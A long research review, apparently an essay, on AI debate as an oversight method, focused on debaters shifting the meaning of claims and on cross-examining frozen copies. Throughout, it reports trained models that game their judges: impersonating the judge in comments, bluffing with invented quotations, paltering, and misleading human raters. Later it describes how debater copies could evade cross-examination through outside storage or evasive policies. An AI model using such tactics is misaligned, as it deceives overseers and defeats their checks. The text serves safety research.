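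One remedy they suggest is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its attack to the proposer's final statement, but it could still save a new claim for a turn that nobody can answer. They also suggest heavily penalizing the critic whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless.

The proposer kept getting better at mathematics even as the judge got worse, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. With the weak judge, the proposer ended up more accurate than a model trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on the true answers. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

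### A judge that stayed reliable

Kenton and colleagues got better results from a similar experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

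With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak without a critic was 72.6%, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. When the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

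The result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. A limit also restricts honest critics. Barnes and colleagues' sentence exposing the iceberg switch would fit within 50 words, but exposing an argument with several ambiguous terms might take more.

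The critic in the main DeepMind experiment also had the last word, so speaking last does not always ruin the judge's accuracy. But that critic spoke only once, so it had no earlier statement to reverse. Kenton and colleagues point to another difference. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the debaters and judge could already solve most of the easier problems before training. The experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

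### Quibbles about what the question means

The DeepMind critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, and to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers.

The debate-training experiments come closest to equivocation when a critic exploits an ambiguous question. For example, a question might ask how many numbers give 1 when raised to the fourth power. The answer is two if only real numbers count (1 and −1) and four if complex numbers do too. If the solver says two, a critic can insist on the complex reading and call the answer wrong. The critic does not equivocate, because it uses "numbers" in only one sense. It attacks a reading the solver did not intend, as an unfair critic does when accusing someone of a motte-and-bailey.

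The quibbles rarely persuaded the judge, but they still earned some reward. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each debate and divided the reward in proportion to the votes. A quibble that won two of the eight votes would earn the critic 0.25, whereas it would earn nothing under a majority vote. Averaging gives the debaters a smoother signal to learn from, but it also rewards tactics that usually fail.

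Instructions did little to restrain the critic. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against the solver. The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. Solvers given this instruction gradually ignored it and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

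*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained on whether they persuaded a listener. Teaching the models acceptable strategies beforehand cut their use of distortion and coercion by 16% to 45%, but they soon returned to the old strategies as training continued. Their written reasoning showed that they could identify the strategies the guidance prohibited. Penalising distortion and coercion directly worked better, and it reduced coercion more than distortion.

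An instruction not to shift claims might fail in the same way once shifting them earned reward. Penalizing shifts would require someone or something to detect them, and if the judge could do that reliably, equivocation would not be a problem.

### When the judge cannot check

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable and the solver's first answers more accurate, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Allowing a reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

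A critic that can identify the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with access to the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. An honest debater that has detected a change of meaning could also struggle to convince the judge.

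*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks more closely at when a critic helps a judge. The study involved no training. Stronger models answered programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judged the answers with or without a critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer but had to keep its position, which rules out a back-stab. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself, and the gain from debate on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything.

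| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
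| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

*The ranges cover debates with and without rebuttals. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.*

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tried to verify the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models.

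A judge who only summarises would be nearly useless against equivocation. They might note that the car seller says he checked the car and that his opponent disputes what this means, then believe whoever sounded more confident.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. This result is weak evidence about shifting claims, because the debaters could not change position and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Rebuttals might matter more against equivocation, since a debater may not reveal which reading of a claim it is relying on until it has to reply.

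### Searching for the most convincing argument

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper way to study the pressure to win. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model acted as judge and scored the debates. Using a method called best-of-N, the researchers favoured the solutions that the judge scored highest and measured how often they were correct. Choosing from a larger sample selects more strongly for solutions that convince the judge, much as longer training would.

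On programming problems without a critic, more pressure made the solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Favouring the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had reached the opposite view, because a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave them no improvement over having no critic. The best-of-N study covered only 28 problems in its main analysis, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

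One published example shows the kind of critique that selection can reward. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. After a critique that found no case where the formula failed, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to another critique, the formula gave 6 for a star with two arms, each one step long, when the answer should be 4. After that critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

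The formula is wrong, but so is the critique, because the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one tip. Each attempt to reach the other tip then takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and has an even chance of success. On average this takes two attempts, or four more steps. The judge reached the right verdict through a counterexample that contained an error, and selection would favour that critique over a more careful one that persuaded the judge less.

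Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already produces. If Sonnet almost never equivocated in this way, 50 samples might contain no examples. Training, however, can gradually make a rare tactic common.

### From AI judges to people

The judges so far were all AI models, and some of what fooled them would probably not fool people. A person would probably notice if a critic praised a solution and then called it a disaster, and would be unlikely to mistake a comment inside a solution for their own verdict. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so humans overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

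An AI judge could be better or worse than a human at catching equivocation. It processes the whole transcript and does not get bored, so it may be better at comparing two distant passages. But it can also skip the comparison, as the two weaker judges in the table often did. The training results carry over best to human judges where they concern incentives, because a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to keep a claim fixed, whoever is judging.

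In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about stories and defend its answers. A second model, trained on human judgments, supplied the reward. 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to check each answer against the story. Ten students had ten minutes each to check computer programs from a similar experiment.

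| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences about chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with invented or selective evidence and subtler errors about cause and effect. Wells and colleagues' critic changed in the opposite way. The story model's change fits the idea that training to satisfy people removes the contradictions they notice and leaves faults that are harder to spot. However, Wen and colleagues based their before-and-after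 comparison on reading examples and did not count equivocations.

The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward never received the stories. The trained model could therefore learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original setup, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

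With full stories, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the test on people. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human raters often cannot check a long text either.

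The original figures are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They may be more relevant to a debater assigned a wrong answer, which also cannot earn its reward by being right. But a debate judge would hear from an opponent who could point out the faults, and the readers in this experiment did not.

### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied kinds of language closer to the car seller's. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. One kind is weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid a definite claim, as in "may help in some cases". Another is paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.

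In one test, an AI assistant helped a customer choose a product. The assistant had information about the product's features, but the customer could see only the price. Training for immediate customer satisfaction made the assistant much less honest. When it had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed in 84.5% of cases that the product had it, up from 20.9% before the training. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still claimed in 67.9% of cases that the product had it, up from 11.8%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the training had changed what the assistant told customers much more than its assessment of what was true.

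Those are false or unsupported statements, which an opponent could refute. But the subtler kinds also became more common, with paltering up 57.8% and weasel words up 26.8%. On two other sets of questions, the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%.

Paltering also harmed customers more after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value customers got from their decisions, holding the others constant. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. Weasel words had a small harmful effect before training and no significant effect afterwards.

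Both categories could help a debater equivocate, though neither is the same as equivocation. "I've checked it" is paltering if the seller hopes the buyer will imagine a mechanic's inspection. It becomes part of an equivocation once the seller defends the weak reading and argues from the strong one. A vague qualifier may do little harm in a shopping conversation but still give a debater a weaker claim to retreat to. These tests had no opponent who could force the assistant to retreat, so the experiment could not show whether it would later return to the stronger claim.

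The counts are also approximate. An AI model labelled the replies, and the people Liang and colleagues asked to do the same agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI's labels matched the human majority in 70–90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the people agreed. If people cannot agree on which statements are evasive, a penalty for evasive language would be hard to apply fairly.

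### Why checking each claim is not enough

The largest experiment on people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. In one part, a separate model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that one. With open Llama models, this moved people's opinions a further 2.32 percentage points towards the AI's position, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

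The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. Choosing the most persuasive reply added about one checkable claim per conversation, and conditions with more such claims were generally more persuasive. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the loss of accuracy may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

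A long list of claims makes equivocation somewhat harder to notice, because the listener has more to remember and there are more places where a word could change its meaning. Hackenburg and colleagues could not have detected equivocation, because they rated the accuracy of each claim separately, and each of the car seller's statements could pass such a check.

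## Cross-examination: questioning a copy that cannot adapt its answer

The car seller can change what "checked" means because he explains the word only after hearing the buyer's objection. Nobody can go back and question him as he was just after he said "I've checked it". But an AI debater is a program, so its operators can restore it to an earlier state. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates relied on this for cross-examination, its main remedy for ambiguity.

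Barnes told Filan that the idea was mostly not hers. After giving up on having debaters list their claims in advance, she discussed the problem with Christiano. He mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

### How the questioning works

Under the rule Barnes described, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it, before learning what came next. Suppose the dishonest debater has argued that X is true, that X implies Y, and that Y therefore follows. The honest debater then proceeds in four steps:

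1. It calls up a copy of its opponent from just after that argument. The copy knows what the opponent knew then, but has seen none of the later objections.
2. It asks the copy which reading of X it meant.
3. If the copy gives the weak reading, the honest debater attacks "X implies Y". If the copy gives the strong reading, the honest debater attacks "X is true".
4. If the opponent defends itself by switching to the other reading, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

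The honest debater now learns the reading before it chooses a step to attack, and in the idealised game it always wins when play goes in this order. With a language model, the copy is easy to make. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the operators can remove the debate's earlier messages from the text the model reads before it answers.

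Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so unlike a question to the live opponent, it takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it. It also lets the honest debater ask a question late. The debater may notice only in the fifth round that an argument depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air. By then the live opponent knows which answer its argument needs, so the debater can instead ask a copy from the first round, before the opponent knew which answer would help.

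The honest debater also makes the judge's task easier by quoting the copy's answer beside the opponent's new defence, because the two visibly contradict each other, as in an open reversal. Human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates punished exposed lies heavily. A weak AI judge may not, since the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment often sided with a critic that had openly reversed itself.

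In the OpenAI team's sample debate about primes, the honest debater asked the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answered that it meant greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacked the claim that there are two primes in that range, since 7 is the only one. If the copy had included both 5 and 10, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

### Cross-examining the iceberg argument

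To answer the argument that the tub overflows because the iceberg's displacement increases, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice.

Suppose the copy answers that the claim about displacement refers only to the ice. The claim is then true, so the honest debater accepts it and attacks the conclusion. The tub overflows only if the total displacement rises, and the copy has said that the claim was not about the total.

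Suppose instead that the copy answers "the ice and the air." The honest debater then attacks the claim that displacement increases. The air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water, and total displacement stays the same.

The copy might also refuse to choose, or say that neither option is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to meet the complaint and, if the copy still evades it, quote the evasion to the judge. The OpenAI team reasons that a debater should not be able to build on a claim it would not affirm. If the copy calls a claim badly framed and neither true nor false, and the live opponent later relies on that claim, the honest debater can quote the copy. A debater has to say something specific to reach a wrong answer, and the team hopes this will force it to commit itself somewhere.

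"Displacement" and "weight" are ambiguous too. The honest debater can also ask copies those questions and show the judge only the answer that exposes the error.

### Why asking five times helps

A dishonest debater might avoid settling on a reading, so that each copy picks one at random. But the copies cannot hear one another, so they cannot keep their answers consistent. Suppose each copy says "only the ice" with probability 0.6 and "the ice and the air" otherwise. If the honest debater questions five copies, it gets the answer "only the ice" at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99. It gets both answers, and so has a contradiction to show the judge, with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or about 0.91.

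| Chance that a copy says "only the ice" | Five copies say it at least once | Five copies contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 94% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

*Author's calculation, assuming two possible answers and independent copies.*

The honest debater finds fewer contradictions when its opponent's copies answer more consistently, but it also needs them less. If the copies say "only the ice" 95% of the time, the opponent has more or less committed itself to that reading, and the honest debater can attack the step that the reading makes false.

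Repetition could also hurt an honest debater. Suppose its copies misspeak 2% of the time. If a dishonest opponent asks the same question fifty times, there is a 64% chance that at least one answer will be wrong, and the opponent could quote that one. A fair rule would have to limit the number of questions or let the judge see how often each answer came up.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Barnes and Christiano's work introducing cross-examination extends this to all of NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a 100-symbol question could need a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

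A colouring puzzle shows where the extra power comes from. Three points are all linked to one another, and Alice claims she can colour each one red or blue so that linked points always differ. This is impossible, since two of the three must match. But if the judge has time to hear about only two points, Alice can say "red" for one and "blue" for the other, whichever two Bob asks about. Like the dishonest debater with X1 and X2, she waits to hear the question and then gives answers that fit it.

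Now Bob asks one copy of Alice about one point and another copy about a different point. Neither copy knows which point the other was asked about, so Alice can be consistent only by fixing a colour for every point in advance. Two points must then share a colour, and if Bob knows what the copies will say, he asks about those two.

The same method works for colouring a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points with three colours, provided a short program can compute which points are linked. Nobody could write out the whole colouring, but naming a point takes only 100 bits, so each question and answer is short. If a valid colouring exists, the honest Alice chooses one and all her copies answer from it. If none exists, Bob can find a linked pair for which her copies' answers reveal that she has no valid colouring. This puzzle is as hard as any problem in NEXP, because a computer can quickly translate every other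 problem in the class into this form.

The OpenAI team applied the idea to the long computation whose intermediate states do not fit in the transcript. If copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate are asked about a single bit of a single state, one answer will be more common than the other. The more common answers for all the bits together describe the whole computation, although nobody writes it down. The honest debater can therefore halve the dispute repeatedly, as if its opponent had committed to every state, until they disagree about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater keeps to its copies' usual answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it gives a different answer for any bit, the honest debater asks several fresh copies about that bit and quotes the contradiction.

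Research on games suggests that NEXP may also be close to the limit. A debater and its copies resemble a team whose members hold different information. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lecture notes by Demaine and Heroor (2014), places team games with imperfect information in NEXP if the number of moves has a fixed bound. Without such a bound, no program can solve all of them.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The debaters must have unlimited computing power, since an honest Alice has to find a colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ points and Bob has to find the flaw in a false colouring. Barnes told Filan that unlimited computing power was obviously a totally unreasonable assumption about real models. The judge must also rule correctly on the small claims that remain.

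Bob must also know what Alice's copies would say. The OpenAI team justified this assumption by making the debaters copies of each other, but a commenter on its report objected that copies need not know the same things. For example, two copies of one person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own puzzle. The reply was that the debaters would share their internal computation as well as their training, though the team was not certain that this would work. In practice, Bob can ask a copy before he attacks instead of predicting its answer, but he still has to know which question to ask.

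### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win with a realistic amount of work, even if its opponent has no such limit. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step.

Suppose a task takes T steps, each of which a person could check. Without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the dispute, and the judge reads about log T complete states of the computation. For a task of a million steps, that is around twenty states, each of which may be very long. With cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the judge consults human judgement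 a fixed number of times, however long the task is.

No copy answers questions in this protocol, which only needs the judge to read selected parts of the transcript. That still fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of cross-examination, which covers both selective reading and questioning copies. Their 2026 paper on the judge's time also uses the term for this kind of protocol. Writing everything out is simpler than questioning copies, but it works only when the argument is short enough to write out.

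| | Copies answer questions? | What debate can settle | Honest debater's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | No | PSPACE | Unlimited |
| The OpenAI team's cross-examination | Yes | NEXP | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human judgements | No | Tasks whose every step a person could check | Slightly more than doing the task |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying human judgements | Yes, to produce random numbers | The same, if small errors do not add up | More, depending on sensitivity to errors |

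Copies are used again when people's judgements vary. In one example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about which flaws are clear, so Alice estimates that three-quarters of human raters would call a certain study flawed. The debaters then draw a random number to decide whether the review treats it as flawed.

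Neither debater should control the number that is compared with Alice's estimate, so each asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the copies give 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. Since 0.3 is below Alice's estimate of 0.75, the study counts as flawed in the review. Neither copy has access to the other's number, so the result is random if even one of them chose at random. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 0.75.

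Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also wrote a version of this result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the task, but it does depend on how much errors in individual judgements can change the final result. Even if the result never changes by more than the largest single error, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

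Doubly-efficient debate does not cover all of NEXP, because it is limited to arguments that a patient person could have checked in full. Its raters may also reintroduce ambiguity. A rater who sees only one step and the earlier lines it depends on might take "displacement" in whatever sense makes that step sound right. If raters did this regularly, each step of an equivocal argument could pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to human judgement that is wrong on some set of questions.

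The protocol also tolerates small errors, which a debater can exploit without losing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that Alice can bias every estimate slightly in one direction and so convey information about a matter the judge was not asked to assess. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. They propose that the cross-examiner also look for a persistent bias across recent rounds. In ordinary language, a debater that keeps to one meaning can still choose which truths to emphasise.

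### Cutting the copies off

Cross-examination fails if the copies can pass messages to each other. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method in which a checker questions a single model, restores it to a saved state and asks something else. The model's answer cannot depend on the other questions, because it has no memory of them. Guan and colleagues stress that this guarantee disappears if the model can access storage that the checker does not also restore. A debater could, for example, record in an outside file what it told the last questioner.

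Their method needs no honest opponent, but it works only on robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the individual judgements change. A model defending a wrong result must therefore get more than that share of judgements wrong, so a random sample will probably include an error. In a test based on the 2018 digit experiment, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for computations that involved 67 million. The iceberg argument is not robust, because a single shift in the meaning of "the iceberg" is enough to change the answer, so an honest debater is still needed to find that step.

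### Two versions for people

The OpenAI team's debaters were people, whom nobody can copy, so the team looked for rules that would create the same incentives.

In the first version, the debaters backtrack. If Bob answers a question about an earlier statement in a way Alice did not expect, they return to the round in which he made the statement, and he confirms what he meant. They replay the debate from there, and Alice may argue differently. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which is as good as knowing the other side's commitments from the start.

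This version depends on good faith. A debater about to lose could keep asking to backtrack, and the two sides have to talk openly enough to know each other's views. The team accepted this because it was using people to test rules meant for machines, and the machines would not need to backtrack.

The second version uses teams of two. Alice's partner and Bob's partner leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition to suit the later debate, she can issue a challenge. Bob's partner, who has not seen the later debate, then gives a definition based on the earlier rounds. Alice's partner tries to tell Bob's definition from his partner's, and Alice wins the whole debate if the guess is right. If Bob has kept to his original meaning, the two definitions should look alike and the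 guess should be no better than chance. If he has shifted, Alice can predict how they will differ. The researchers had not tested this version when they published the rules.

### Bluffs and trick questions

A guess between two definitions is right half the time even if Bob has done nothing wrong. A debater who expects a 20% chance of winning should therefore issue a groundless challenge, which raises that chance to 50%. One commenter called this a fatal flaw in the team version and argued that a groundless challenge should almost never succeed.

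Requiring three correct guesses in a row would cut a bluffer's chances to one in eight. But a partner who could spot real shifts 80% of the time would then succeed in only about half of the justified challenges. AI debaters mostly avoid this problem because the honest side can question many copies and show the judge their answers instead of guessing.

The same commenter suggested that Alice should ask a yes-or-no question and win outright if Bob and his partner answer differently. A bluff would then usually fail against an honest pair. But Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might disagree, such as a version of the puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. In the iceberg debate, she might ask whether a bubble that is open to the water at the bottom is "inside" the ice.

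The natural reply is that only contradictions that affect the argument should count. Another commenter gave the example of one partner saying "dog" and the other "canine", which usually isn't a contradiction. But someone still has to decide which differences matter, and the judge may be unable to do so in an unfamiliar subject. An honest debater can at least explain why the answer to an obscure question makes no difference to its case, while a dishonest debater caught in the X1/X2 pattern cannot truthfully say this because its argument fails on either reading.

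Questions can be ambiguous too. Barnes's team would apply the same rule to them, so that a question means whatever the questioner would have said it meant just after asking it.

### Empty answers and unstable training

Copies that cannot communicate can still follow a shared policy. For example, if only contradictions matter, every copy could answer "yes" to everything. The reply is that answers also count as claims in the debate, which lets the questioner word a question so that "yes" helps its own side. A commenter also proposed reversing the question at random, for example by asking one copy whether an animal is a dog and another whether it is not.

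Subtler evasions are possible. In a guessing game, a player might never choose a secret word and simply give answers that keep as many words as possible in play. If all the copies know this plan, they may all say they have a word in mind, and only asking for the word itself would expose them. The OpenAI team was hopeful about cross-examination but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

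Training might also never stabilise. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another and its opponent cannot predict what they will say. Suppose two copies each choose heads or tails, and win only if they match each other and the opponent guesses wrong. If both always choose heads, the opponent learns to guess heads and they always lose. If each tosses a fair coin, they match half the time and the opponent guesses wrong in half of those cases, so they win a quarter of the games. But against an opponent who guesses at random, two copies that always choose heads would win half. Training would therefore push them towards a fixed choice, the opponent would learn it, and the copies would have to change again. This game has no stable outcome. Although it leaves out most of a debate, the OpenAI team suspected that the same was true of cross-examination.

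Another worry is that both debaters may be dishonest early in training, while the team's judges assume that one side is completely honest. The judges may therefore reward complete honesty but not small improvements in honesty, which would make honesty hard to learn. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first, so training would still favour the more honest side. That depends on judges punishing trivial slips less heavily than lies that matter.

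### The missing test

The OpenAI team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no success rate. Barnes told Filan that it was the rule she was most pleased with.

No one appears to have published a test of cross-examination between language-model debaters as of December 2026. Carro and colleagues mention none in their review of recent debate experiments, and the review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, doesn't either. The plan still lists "path-dependent lying" among the problems that need theoretical work. The test by Guan and colleagues used a digit classifier and no arguments in words.

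The closest evidence from language models is *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which compares a model's answers to the same question in its original context and in altered ones. Across six benchmarks and 16 main models, answers that stayed stable were more likely to be correct. This supports the idea that asking again in a different context helps show whether an answer is well founded. But these models faced no opponent and were not rewarded for giving whichever answer was convenient. A debater in training would have that reward, and might learn to give stable answers vague enough to fit both readings.

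## Putting claims on the record: structured debate and commitment rules

Cross-examination was one rule in a larger debate format that the OpenAI team had developed by early 2020. The other rules make debaters write down their claims where the judge can see them. These rules don't require copies of the debaters, so both people and AI systems can follow them. Argumentation theorists have proposed similar rules since the 1970s, and patent courts enforce one such rule in disputes between companies.

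### One disputed claim at a time

Under the 2019 rules, both sides answer the question at the same time, and each supports its answer with a few short claims. Each side then reads the other's claims and writes objections, again at the same time. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together. The other side either concedes the objection or challenges it. One challenged objection, paired with the claim it attacks, becomes the topic of the next round. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds or run out of challenged objections, the judge decides who won the last round.

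When both debaters write at the same time, the dishonest one can't be the first to break the problem into parts, a tactic that had worked well for dishonest debaters in the free-text debates. Written objections make it harder to ignore a question, because the judge can see which ones have no answer. Restricting each round to one claim makes it harder to change the subject. The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so that the honest side would have to win under unfavourable conditions.

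Several true claims can be misleading together. The team later added the same question to every round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have said? An honest debater who accepts each of its opponent's claims can take that question to the next round and argue that the conclusion doesn't follow.

When the team picked at random which side would choose the next dispute, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time its side was picked. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the dispute. If neither side is willing to do so, the debate ends.

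Debaters can also overstate how sure they are. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team replaced this rule with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes. Relative to its opponent, the dishonest debater then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so it loses about 0.09 points per claim on average.

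Concessions were harder to interpret. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so if both sides accepted a claim, judges could treat it as true. But the team was fairly sure its instructions for interpreting conceded objections were wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning the debate benefits from raising any objection more likely than that to succeed, even a groundless one. The honest debater has reason to challenge the objection only if they are more likely to win that argument than to win the debate after conceding, so a debater may concede a point without believing it.

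These rules settle which sentence the debaters are arguing about, but not what it means. The space limit also pushes even honest debaters towards ambiguous wording. In 250 characters, a debater can fit seven sentences as long as "A checked car needs no mechanic", but only three as long as "A car that its seller has looked over with the engine running needs no mechanic".

The team found an open way to fix the meaning of the original question. A third person, the question-definer, answered queries about what it meant. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, so could not easily favour one side. For claims the debaters made themselves, the team relied on cross-examination.

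### Commitments and how to withdraw them

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed rules for keeping track of what speakers have said. Johnson (2011) explains in *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies* that Hamblin considered formal logic the wrong setting for studying fallacies because it ignores who is speaking and in what context. Hamblin instead studied them in dialogues with agreed rules. Such rules apply to actual statements, so he also needed an account of what statements mean, and *Fallacies* ends with a chapter on equivocation.

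In Hamblin's dialogues, each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the statements they are committed to. A speaker can remove a statement by saying "no commitment". If the store contains both a statement and its denial, the other speaker can say "resolve", and the first speaker has to withdraw one of them. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of someone who says that he never answers a question, admits that this was an answer, and has to weaken "never" to "sometimes".

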